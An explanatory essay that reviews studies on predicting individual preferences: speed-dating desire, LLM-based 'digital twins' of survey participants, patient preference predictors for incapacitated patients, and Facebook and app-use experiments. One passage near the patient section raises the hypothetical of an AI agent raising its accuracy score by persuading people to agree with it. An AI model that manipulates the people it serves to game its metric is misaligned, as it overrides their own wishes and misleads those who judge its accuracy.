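| | Ivan | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Lena | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The ratings Ruth gives average 1 point above the overall average of 5, and so do the ratings Ivan receives. Her general keenness and his popularity together predict that she would rate him 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. She gave him 8, and the extra point is particular to the two of them or due to chance.

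In "Is Romantic Desire Predictable?" (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tried to predict how keen people were on their dates, how popular they were with them, and how much of the desire was particular to a pair. Before the dates, participants answered more than a hundred questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner. A machine-learning method predicted some of people's keenness and some of their popularity from the answers, but no combination of answers predicted the desire particular to a pair.

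Popularity probably also explains why one stranger's rating helped so much in Gilbert and colleagues' speed-dating study. But Harari imagines Google advising a user who is choosing between two suitors, and for that it would need to predict the part of attraction particular to each pair. The user's general keenness is the same for both men, and their popularity shows only which of them most people would prefer. The negative result doesn't prove that this part is unpredictable, because people gave their answers before they met, and questionnaires may leave out whatever matters, such as how two people talk to each other.

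### Simulating one person with a language model

Language models can take in much more information about a person than Likes or ratings. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it survey questions without showing it the person's answers. The newest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

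Two weeks later the participants took the survey again, which gave a measure of their test-retest consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
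| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. On this measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92 per cent and always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent, so 92 per cent does not mean near-perfect knowledge of a person. Measuring the improvement over the most common answer is more informative. The simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that answer's accuracy and people's own consistency, or about two thirds, and the interview alone covers half.

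That is a real achievement, but much of it comes from using what people had already said. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. The simulation can infer this only because of what the student told the interviewer, and the student already knows it.

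The interviews didn't help with choices that involved money. Participants played five games with real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation that used interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If the same is true of sleep, an interview with Ruth would predict what she says about it better than it would predict when she goes to bed.

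### Why consistency is not a ceiling

A future model could match people's answers more often than they match themselves. This would not show that it knew them better. Suppose Ruth has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but misreads or misclicks some of the time, so that she gives her usual answer with probability *p*. Her answers on two occasions agree if both are usual or both are slips, which has a probability of

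*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p*, the chance that a person gives her usual answer, is 0.9, her answers on two occasions will match 82 per cent of the time. A model that always gave her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. It would score 8 points above her own consistency because it avoids her occasional slips, not because it has information about her views that she lacks.

People sometimes give inconsistent answers because they are torn rather than by mistake. If Ruth is torn about late nights and answers according to her mood, a model that predicts her most common answer misses her ambivalence. A retest score doesn't distinguish ambivalence from mistakes.

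### Being right without telling people apart

A larger set of tests had much less favorable results. Researchers and companies often call a simulation of a particular person a *digital twin*. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on the same people and their twins, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

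Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones for each of 164 outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
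| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |

Five hundred answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person. The correlation improved more but stayed low.

These results are compatible with the interview study, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 80 per cent of people give the common answer to every question, a model that always gives it is right 80 per cent of the time and tells no one apart. Now suppose that eight out of ten people say yes to a question. A second model picks out two people who it predicts will say no, and is right about one of them. It makes two mistakes, since it wrongly picked one person and missed another, so it is also right 80 per cent of the time. But the correlation between its predictions and the answers is

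(7 × 1 − 1 × 1) / √(8 × 2 × 8 × 2) = 0.375

The first model never varies its predictions, so they contain no information about who will say no.

Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study reported higher correlations partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Ruth rates holidays 9 and dental surgery 2. A model can get a high correlation across her answers, and across Lena's, just from the information that people like holidays and dislike dental surgery.

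The arithmetic doesn't explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues' best simulations agreed with the real person on 73 per cent of questions and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent, so they picked up individual differences. The twins in the larger set of tests were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. The subject matter is one likely reason. A two-hour conversation about someone's life touches on religion, family and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. The other participants answered questions less related to their earlier answers, such as whether they approved of employers using algorithms to hire people. Peng and colleagues also tried several other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest at best.

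One smaller finding was that the twins' answers gave lower figures for Netflix and TikTok use than people's own answers did. The two sets of answers also correlated more weakly wherever one answer was more socially acceptable than another. If a company asked Ruth's twin about her late evenings, the answer might well put her bedtime too early.

### Twins that reason too well

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six language models' simulations of people on 17 tasks with known human answers. Overall accuracy was between 68 and 72 per cent, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the correlations were no better than chance.

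Many of the errors arose because the models were more knowledgeable or more logical than people are. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries Africa has drift towards that number, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93 per cent of the time. When asked about a vaccine with some risk of harm, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but with five models, fewer than 10 per cent of the twins refused.

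Zhang and Ma also checked whether a personality score means the same thing for twins as for people. This requires each question to be equally strongly related to the trait in both groups, a condition psychologists call *metric invariance*. An answer about worrying, for instance, might be a stronger sign of an anxious personality in twins than in people. In one of their studies, no comparison between people and twins met this condition, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. A twin could therefore have the same anxiety score as Ruth for different reasons, and the score would be a poor basis for predicting what else she would say.

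When Ruth's twin accepts the vaccine, its answer could be her informed preference, which would be a defence of these errors, but it could just as well be the language model's usual answer, which is much the same whoever it is imitating. A high acceptance rate among all the twins is therefore no evidence that they give informed preferences. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people read the relevant facts and then answer again, would show whether they move to the answers their own twins gave. If Ruth moved and Lena didn't, and their twins had differed in the same way, that would be some evidence for the defence.

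### Average effects and particular people

A company's simulation might correctly reproduce how much autoplay lengthens the average evening but not show whether autoplay affects Ruth. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for this kind of gap between average and individual predictions in 12 behavioural experiments, using published predictions for the same people that Peng and colleagues had studied.

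The researchers subtracted the average answer in each experimental condition from both the human and the simulated answers. The remainders show whether a person answered higher or lower than others who got the same version of the question. The median correlation between the human and simulated remainders was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in the twins, but the correlation between their remainders was 0.003. The twins showed the framing effect but gave almost no information about which people would answer above or below the average for their version of the question.

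Wang and colleagues then asked how much human data such predictions could replace. With unlimited simulated answers, a correlation of ρ can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To make up for recruiting only 90 per cent of the planned participants, ρ² must exceed 1 − 0.9, so ρ must be above about 0.32. The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26, so the twins could not make up for the missing tenth in any of them.

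The predictions came from a fairly small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the researchers also tested newer models. These predicted how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, which should have been easier because a person's party is obviously relevant. The best model's average correlation was 0.22. More detailed descriptions of people helped some models and made others worse.

This demanding standard matters most to researchers who want to save money on surveys. A company might be satisfied with an accurate average, but a system meant to serve one person's interests needs to capture how she differs from the average, which these simulations mostly failed to do.

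### A fair contest with the person

None of these tests compared the model's predictions with people's predictions of themselves. In Park and colleagues' study, people answered the same survey questions a second time but did not forecast their answers. To show that a model predicts Ruth better than she predicts herself, a test would have to collect forecasts from both about something not yet known, such as how satisfied she will be, what she will regret or what she will do, and later compare them with the outcome.

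Kleinberg and co-authors (2023) use the term *inversion problem* for the problem of inferring a state of mind from behaviour. A later report of satisfaction does not show that state directly either, but researchers can test the inference against it.

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on four nights, Ruth predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how satisfied she will be the next morning if she stays up. A model also predicts her satisfaction, and she stays up on all four nights.

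| | Satisfaction next morning | Ruth's forecast | Model's forecast | Ruth's forecast minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Thursday | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average squared error | | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The model's error is half of Ruth's, although it only predicts her average every night. Ruth could tell that Tuesday would be better than Monday, but her forecasts were 2 points too high on average. Once she corrects for that, she easily beats the model. Her average was the one useful fact she lacked, and the best use of it would be to tell her. To show convincingly that the model predicts better than Ruth, a test would have to compare it with her corrected forecasts, on nights not used to make the correction.

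Three other conditions would make the contest fair. Ruth should see her own viewing log, since otherwise she might lose only because her memory is worse than a computer's. The researchers should reward her for accuracy, as Morris and colleagues did with their observers. They should also hide the model's forecast until she has reported her satisfaction, because telling her at eleven that she will regret the evening could make her more likely to regret it.

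People can also make forecasts of their own behaviour come true. If Ruth says she will be asleep by midnight, she can make this true by putting her phone away. Her forecast would then beat the model's because she can decide what to do, which the model can't do for her. Forecasts of satisfaction and regret are therefore better tests of self-knowledge than forecasts of bedtimes, though satisfaction and regret are harder to measure.

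Advice also requires predictions about both options. If Ruth stays up, nobody finds out how she would have felt after an early night. To deal with this, she could agree to toss a coin on some evenings and follow the result. Over a few months, researchers could check both sides' forecasts of how much better or worse she feels after staying up against the results. They would have to decide in advance whether to judge by her opinion the next morning or a year later.

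Direct comparisons of this kind appear to be rare. None of the simulation studies described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, compared a model's forecast of someone's later satisfaction, regret or behaviour with the person's own forecast. The closest evidence is still Gilbert and colleagues' finding that one stranger's rating of a speed date could predict a woman's enjoyment more accurately than her own forecast. The comparison is sometimes impossible when it matters most, as with predicting the treatment wishes of patients who cannot speak. But for most people it would take only a small addition to a study like Park and colleagues', whose participants already returned after two weeks. In the first session, participants could predict how satisfied they would be with their evenings over those two weeks, and the researchers could withhold these forecasts from the simulation.

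## A case study: predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

An unconscious patient cannot make a forecast to compare with a model's, or say whether the model was right. The 2024 editorial *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator with a severe infection. Low blood pressure has damaged her brain, and her kidneys are failing. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis, and they are trying to remember anything she said that would indicate what she would want.

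When a patient cannot speak, doctors first look for an advance directive, a document in which she set out her wishes beforehand. If she left none, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes a *substituted judgement*, deciding as the patient would have decided if she were able to. A surrogate who knows little about her wishes chooses whatever seems best for her. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, the law in many Western countries follows a similar order. In the United States, at least 70 per cent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5 per cent of the patients can make that decision themselves.

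Many surrogates don't follow this order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### How often relatives guess right

Researchers usually test surrogates with imaginary cases. They might ask a patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she had been in a coma for months after a stroke, and ask a relative to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the combined result of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would assign, and in several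 studies doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

Evidence is mixed on whether relatives predict a patient's wishes more accurately if they have discussed them beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions mostly make relatives less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

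A relative can also score highly while knowing little about what the patient wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 people said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted 192 answers correctly, or 96 per cent, but guessing "yes" for everyone would have got 195 right. The surrogates identified only one of the five people who would have refused.

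A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group says yes, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so *c* = 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.9513, and κ = (0.96 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513) = 0.18. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

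### Wishes that change

A predictor must also account for patients who change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had suggested that such wishes were stable, but they relied on studies that measured them only twice, a short time apart.

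Researchers found more changes when they asked more often. This is partly because they counted any patient who changed her answer at least once, even if she said yes, then no, then yes again and so ended with her original wish. The review therefore doesn't show how likely a patient's recorded wish is to match her wish on the day of an emergency.

Some wishes are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Of those who answered every time, 86 per cent gave stable ratings for the importance of comfort, but only 61 per cent gave stable ratings for the importance of extending life. Decisions about ventilators and dialysis often depend on how much a patient wants to extend her life.

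To see how this limits a predictor, let *a* be its accuracy at reproducing the answers patients once recorded, and *s* the share of patients who would give the same yes-or-no answer in the emergency. If its errors are unrelated to who changes their mind, its accuracy in the emergency is

*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

The second term covers wrong predictions that become right because the patient has changed her mind. If *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.75, the result is 0.70. With the same *s*, a predictor that reproduced every recorded answer would still be right only 75 per cent of the time. To do better, it would have to predict which patients will change their minds, perhaps by using evidence such as a new diagnosis.

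It is also unclear which of a patient's wishes the system should predict. Murali and colleagues found studies in which depression, distress, hopelessness or a poor understanding of the prognosis were associated with changes in patients' wishes. If a woman wanted dialysis most weeks but refused it in a bad week and then lost consciousness, her most recent wish may not be the best guide to what she would have decided.

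### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested using the preferences of similar people. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter his characteristics and condition into a computer, which would estimate from survey data how likely he is to want antibiotics.

They didn't have the data to build this, so they tried a much cruder rule. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both scores are higher than the overall 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

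Strikingly, relatives who had known the patient for years did no better than the rule, which treats every patient in a given condition alike. But the totals don't show whether the rule and the relatives were right about the same patients. If they were often wrong about different patients, a family that saw the rule's prediction might do better than either would alone.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a *Patient Preference Predictor*. Large surveys would record which treatments people would want in various conditions, and the predictor would use the links between their answers and characteristics such as age and sex to estimate what a patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea, though a common view was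 that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### Predicting from the patient's own records

Critics objected that such a predictor ignores the patient's own values and reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Brian Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposed training an existing language model further on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors could then use the model to predict what that person would choose.

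*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, the first working predictor to use machine learning. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest.

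All three models predicted these wishes more accurately than the participants' partners, who would often have to decide for them. The best model was right 70.6 per cent of the time. But in another sample from the same Swiss survey, 65.2 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. If the two samples were similar, the best model was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "yes".

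Language models have scored similarly in other tests. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70 per cent of choices between two treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with 5 sample answers to 64 per cent with 10, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier poster by the same group, describes a test on 50 synthetic patients derived from real patients' choices. Real patients may be less consistent than synthetic ones. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later wrote in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that it is unclear whether language models can predict how individuals' choices differ.

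### When the stated wish rests on a mistake

The 65.2 per cent figure comes from *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. Participants also estimated how likely a 70-year-old who receives resuscitation outside hospital is to be discharged alive. Only 9.3 per cent judged this correctly, and they were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for social, health and regional differences. People who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation.

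Suppose the woman on the ventilator had once said in a survey that she would want resuscitation because she thought most people survive it. A model that predicts "yes" for her counts as correct, even if she would have said no after five minutes with a doctor. A model of stated wishes can therefore become more accurate by better predicting answers that rest on mistaken beliefs.

The mistake matters especially here because a patient who could decide for herself would normally discuss the treatment with a doctor first. Substituted judgement is therefore closer to an informed preference than to an answer on a form, but Starke and colleagues scored their models against form answers.

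The Swiss result is a correlation, so it doesn't show how many people would change their answer if they learned the real survival rate. People who already distrust aggressive treatment may be more likely to read about it. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants the rate before asking what they want. A model trained on that half's answers would at least reflect the choices of people who had been told the real rate.

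### Fifteen people and an artificial proxy

Some developers want people to teach a model their wishes while they still can. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people train an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them. They first chose what mattered most to them, such as independence or avoiding suffering, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined five situations, from a treatable infection to having only weeks left while relatives disagreed. In each, they made a choice and gave their reasons before seeing the agent's recommendation. The "training" meant adding their latest answers to the model's next instructions.

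Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference. After imagining long dependency in a nursing home, one lowered both the pain and the expense she would accept from 5 to 1 on a scale of 10. But participants also changed settings to steer the agent, so some of the nine may not have changed their minds.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent, but in nine of those cases they had chosen the opposite before they saw its recommendation. The agent matched their earlier choices in only 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a tool that developers in Singapore are now building, quotes the 86.7 per cent figure as agreement between participants and the system.

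Predicting that every patient would accept resuscitation in the first two situations and refuse it in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices that Sim and colleagues published. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it matched only three fewer choices than an agent that knew each person's goals and reasons.

A group of 15 is too small to settle the question. Even if all 75 decisions were independent, the margin of error on the 75 per cent score would be about 10 points either way. The actual margin is wider because five answers from one person provide less information than answers from five people. Three participants refused resuscitation every time, and another always accepted it. The study shows that people can be drawn into thinking about these decisions, which may be more valuable than the score.

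### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares population predictors with statistical sentencing. A court that gave a man a longer sentence because people of his race reoffend more often would wrong him, even if the statistics were accurate. It should consider only what bears on his own disposition to reoffend. Sharadin thinks a decision about resuscitation should likewise reflect what disposes the particular patient to want or refuse it.

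The comparison is imperfect because the court uses statistics against the defendant to protect other people, while the family would use them to get the patient what she would want. She may well prefer the most accurate method, whatever it relies on. If she said so in advance, following the prediction would respect a decision she actually made. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in their directives whether they would rather have a relative or a predictor decide.

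A patient's reasons still matter, partly because the family can use them to recognize when a prediction doesn't apply. Suppose the children learn that nine in ten women like their mother refuse dialysis. They also find a letter in which she says she would refuse it because her sister spent six miserable years on it. If the doctors expect her to need it for only two weeks, the letter, unlike the statistic, gives the children grounds to think she might accept.

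The bioethicist Marco Annoni goes further and argues that respecting autonomy can't be reduced to satisfying preferences. On this kind of view, even acting on a perfectly accurate prediction could fail to fully respect autonomy, because autonomy also depends on who decides and how. That is persuasive when the patient can still speak, but otherwise someone else has to decide, and the daughter's decision isn't her mother's either. The daughter can, however, understand her mother's reasons and answer for what she does, which is a good argument for giving her the prediction and letting her decide.

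### Objections to using language models

Sharadin also doubts that language models are suited to predicting patients' wishes. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and he sees no reason why that should make them good at predicting medical choices. He points out that models of the atmosphere also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable them to predict what a patient wants. The comparison goes too far, because people write about illness and treatment, whereas weather records contain nothing on the subject. His stronger technical objection is that a model's answer can depend on the politeness or punctuation of the question, and it is hard to see how doctors would find out which wording produces the right answer.

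Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, concede that this is a serious difficulty. They reply that people are also sensitive to how a question is framed, and that only experiments can show whether a model would do better than relatives. They cite Starke and colleagues' results as encouraging, though those models weren't trained on anyone's writing. They also cite the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues.

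Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, answers that those simulations were given the whole interview, while the 2024 proposal was to train a model on years of someone's messages, which she expects to work less well. The objection applies only to that design. Sim and colleagues' agent and the tool in Singapore both learn from structured questions instead.

Giving a language model the person's choices may not help much either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about kidney allocation hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A simple neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time when people had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could remain undecided. Deciding who should get a kidney is different from deciding about one's own treatment. But the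 result suggests that 20 decisions can contain enough information to predict a person's other decisions, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for extracting it.

Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded only for accuracy may also succeed by making people easier to predict. A model consulted after the patient has lost consciousness can't change her wishes, so the risk arises earlier, while people are training it. In Sim and colleagues' study, participants accepted the agent's recommendation in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their choice. Nobody had rewarded the agent for changing their minds, and they may have found its reasons good. But if a developer counted such agreement as accuracy, an agent could raise its score by becoming more persuasive.

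### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani objects to the personalised predictor whether or not the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want. If they do, her family should read that evidence directly, because training a model on it loses information about whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago it was. If they don't, the model will still produce a fluent answer, perhaps in the patient's own style. In Marchegiani's example, it might infer from a man's habit of ordering Chinese food and watching horror films that he would refuse life support. This would again be a prediction based on population patterns, although it would look personal.

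She proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would search the patient's writing and show the family relevant passages word for word, with their dates and contexts, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them.

This seems better than a bare verdict, and the second half of her dilemma is a serious warning. The first half is less convincing, because pieces of evidence that are inconclusive on their own can often settle a question together. The woman on the ventilator may have stopped driving early for fear of hurting someone, complained when a nurse helped her dress, and prayed for a miracle when her husband was dying. Her children could read all three passages and still disagree about dialysis. Relatives are often wrong about a patient's wishes, and a model might combine the evidence more accurately. Researchers could test this by giving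 some surrogates the passages, some a prediction, and some both, then comparing their accuracy.

Medical records, which Earp and colleagues suggested giving extra weight in training, need the same caution as old messages. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on such records could learn what doctors wrote down instead of what patients wanted.

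### Asking the patient afterwards

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that no method of substituted judgement can be fully validated, whether it uses a relative or a machine. The patient may have left no record of what she thought about her situation, and nobody can ask her while she is incapacitated. She may die without recovering, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed her so much that she answers differently than she would have before.

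They recommend continuing to test predictors on healthy people with imaginary cases. Researchers could also follow people who are likely to lose capacity soon, and compare predictions from older data with the wishes those people express shortly before losing it and, where possible, after recovering. These tests are worth doing, but they still use a wish from one time to judge a decision about another time.

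Checking only with survivors could be very misleading. Suppose a system predicts that 60 of 100 patients would want treatment and 40 would refuse it, and doctors follow its predictions. All 40 untreated patients die, and 20 of the 60 treated patients recover. If 18 of those 20 say they are glad they were treated, the system appears to be right 90 per cent of the time, even if all 40 untreated patients had wanted treatment.

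Even the 18 may be glad to be alive without having wanted the treatment beforehand. If the woman on the ventilator wakes up after dialysis and thanks her children, they will know that she is grateful, but not whether she would have agreed to the treatment.

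## Field experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can ask a Facebook user what Facebook is worth to her, have her stop using it for a month, and then ask her how she feels. The price she sets beforehand and her report afterwards are both measures of what is good for her, and they often conflict.

### A month without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked each user for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. They then randomly divided the 61 per cent who asked for less than $102 into a group paid to deactivate and a control group.

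Leaving Facebook for a month freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their scores on a well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 54 per cent of it. After the month, they still used Facebook much less than the control group and asked for less money to leave again.

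Facebook's defenders can argue that people asked for a lot of money to give up something free that makes them slightly unhappy. At an hour of use a day, $100 for four weeks is about $3.60 an hour. The experiment also left out the people who valued Facebook most, because it compared only those who asked for $102 or less. Some of the people left out may run a small business on Facebook or belong to a support group there, and a month away might have made them worse off.

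Allcott and colleagues take the later fall in the price as a sign that the usual measures overstate what users gain from Facebook. The price may have fallen because people had overestimated how much they would miss it. But a month away may also have weakened a habit, so they wanted it less. In that case, both prices could have been accurate when people gave them.

"The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State" (2025), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and many colleagues, reports two much larger experiments, with a total of about 35,000 people, before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. These effects are small, but with so many participants they are unlikely to be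 due to chance. Expectations could still explain part of them, since participants knew whether they had left.

Deactivating Facebook also removes messages from friends, invitations and news along with the ranked feed, so the result compares all of Facebook with whatever people do instead. It can't show whether the same people would have been happier if Facebook had chosen their posts differently.

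### Habit and lack of self-control

People might use an app more than they would like because past use has made them want it more, or because they give in to temptation. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

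A random group received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. If they still used the apps less after the payments stopped, a habit had probably weakened. Another random group could set daily time limits for their apps. They couldn't override most of these limits immediately, and changes took effect only the next day. According to a figure Brown cites, 78 per cent kept binding limits without being paid to, presumably because they expected that they would later use the apps more than they now wanted to.

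| | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus, during the three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, in the next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, in the three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits, over twelve weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

About a third of the bonus's effect remained after the payments ended. Participants predicted this well, yet those who knew a bonus was coming did little to cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the later reduction easier. They seem to have known about the habit without taking it into account when they picked up their phones. An observer who inferred their beliefs from their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they were unaware of the habit.

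The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that lack of self-control accounts for 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use. Their estimate is larger because it includes the effect of habit. An extra half hour of use tonight makes use more tempting tomorrow, so permanently removing the temptation would reduce use more than a few weeks of limits can. The estimate depends on a mathematical model that assumes, for example, that habits fade at a constant rate.

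It also leaves more than two thirds of use unexplained by lack of self-control. While the bonus was in force, people still spent nearly an hour and a half a day on the apps, giving up about $3.65 a day in payments. A defender of the platforms could fairly say that people wanted to spend most of this time on them.

Whether the other 31 per cent is a problem depends on whether what people want in advance counts for more than what they want in the moment. The model defines a lack of self-control as using more today than one would have chosen in advance, so it gives priority to the advance choice, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does. The surveys also asked people for their ideal screen time and guided them through setting limits to match it, so the limits enforced a preference they had stated.

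Independent evidence gives some reason to trust that preference. People with the limits and people with the bonus both reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. Those with the limits gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to them, and the limits' effect had declined only slightly after twelve weeks, so most had not decided that the plan was a mistake. The bonus also raised an index of well-being, mainly by improving concentration and reducing distraction, but did not clearly change happiness or life satisfaction.

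All the participants had answered an advertisement for the study, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people or other years. The experiment is still prominent evidence in the policy debate. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a brief for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, presents evidence from a field experiment to policymakers and notes that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like.

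### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person with perfect self-control might still use an app that she wishes did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Students answered two questions with real stakes. The first was how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while others stayed. The second was how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have the other students at their university deactivate along with them.

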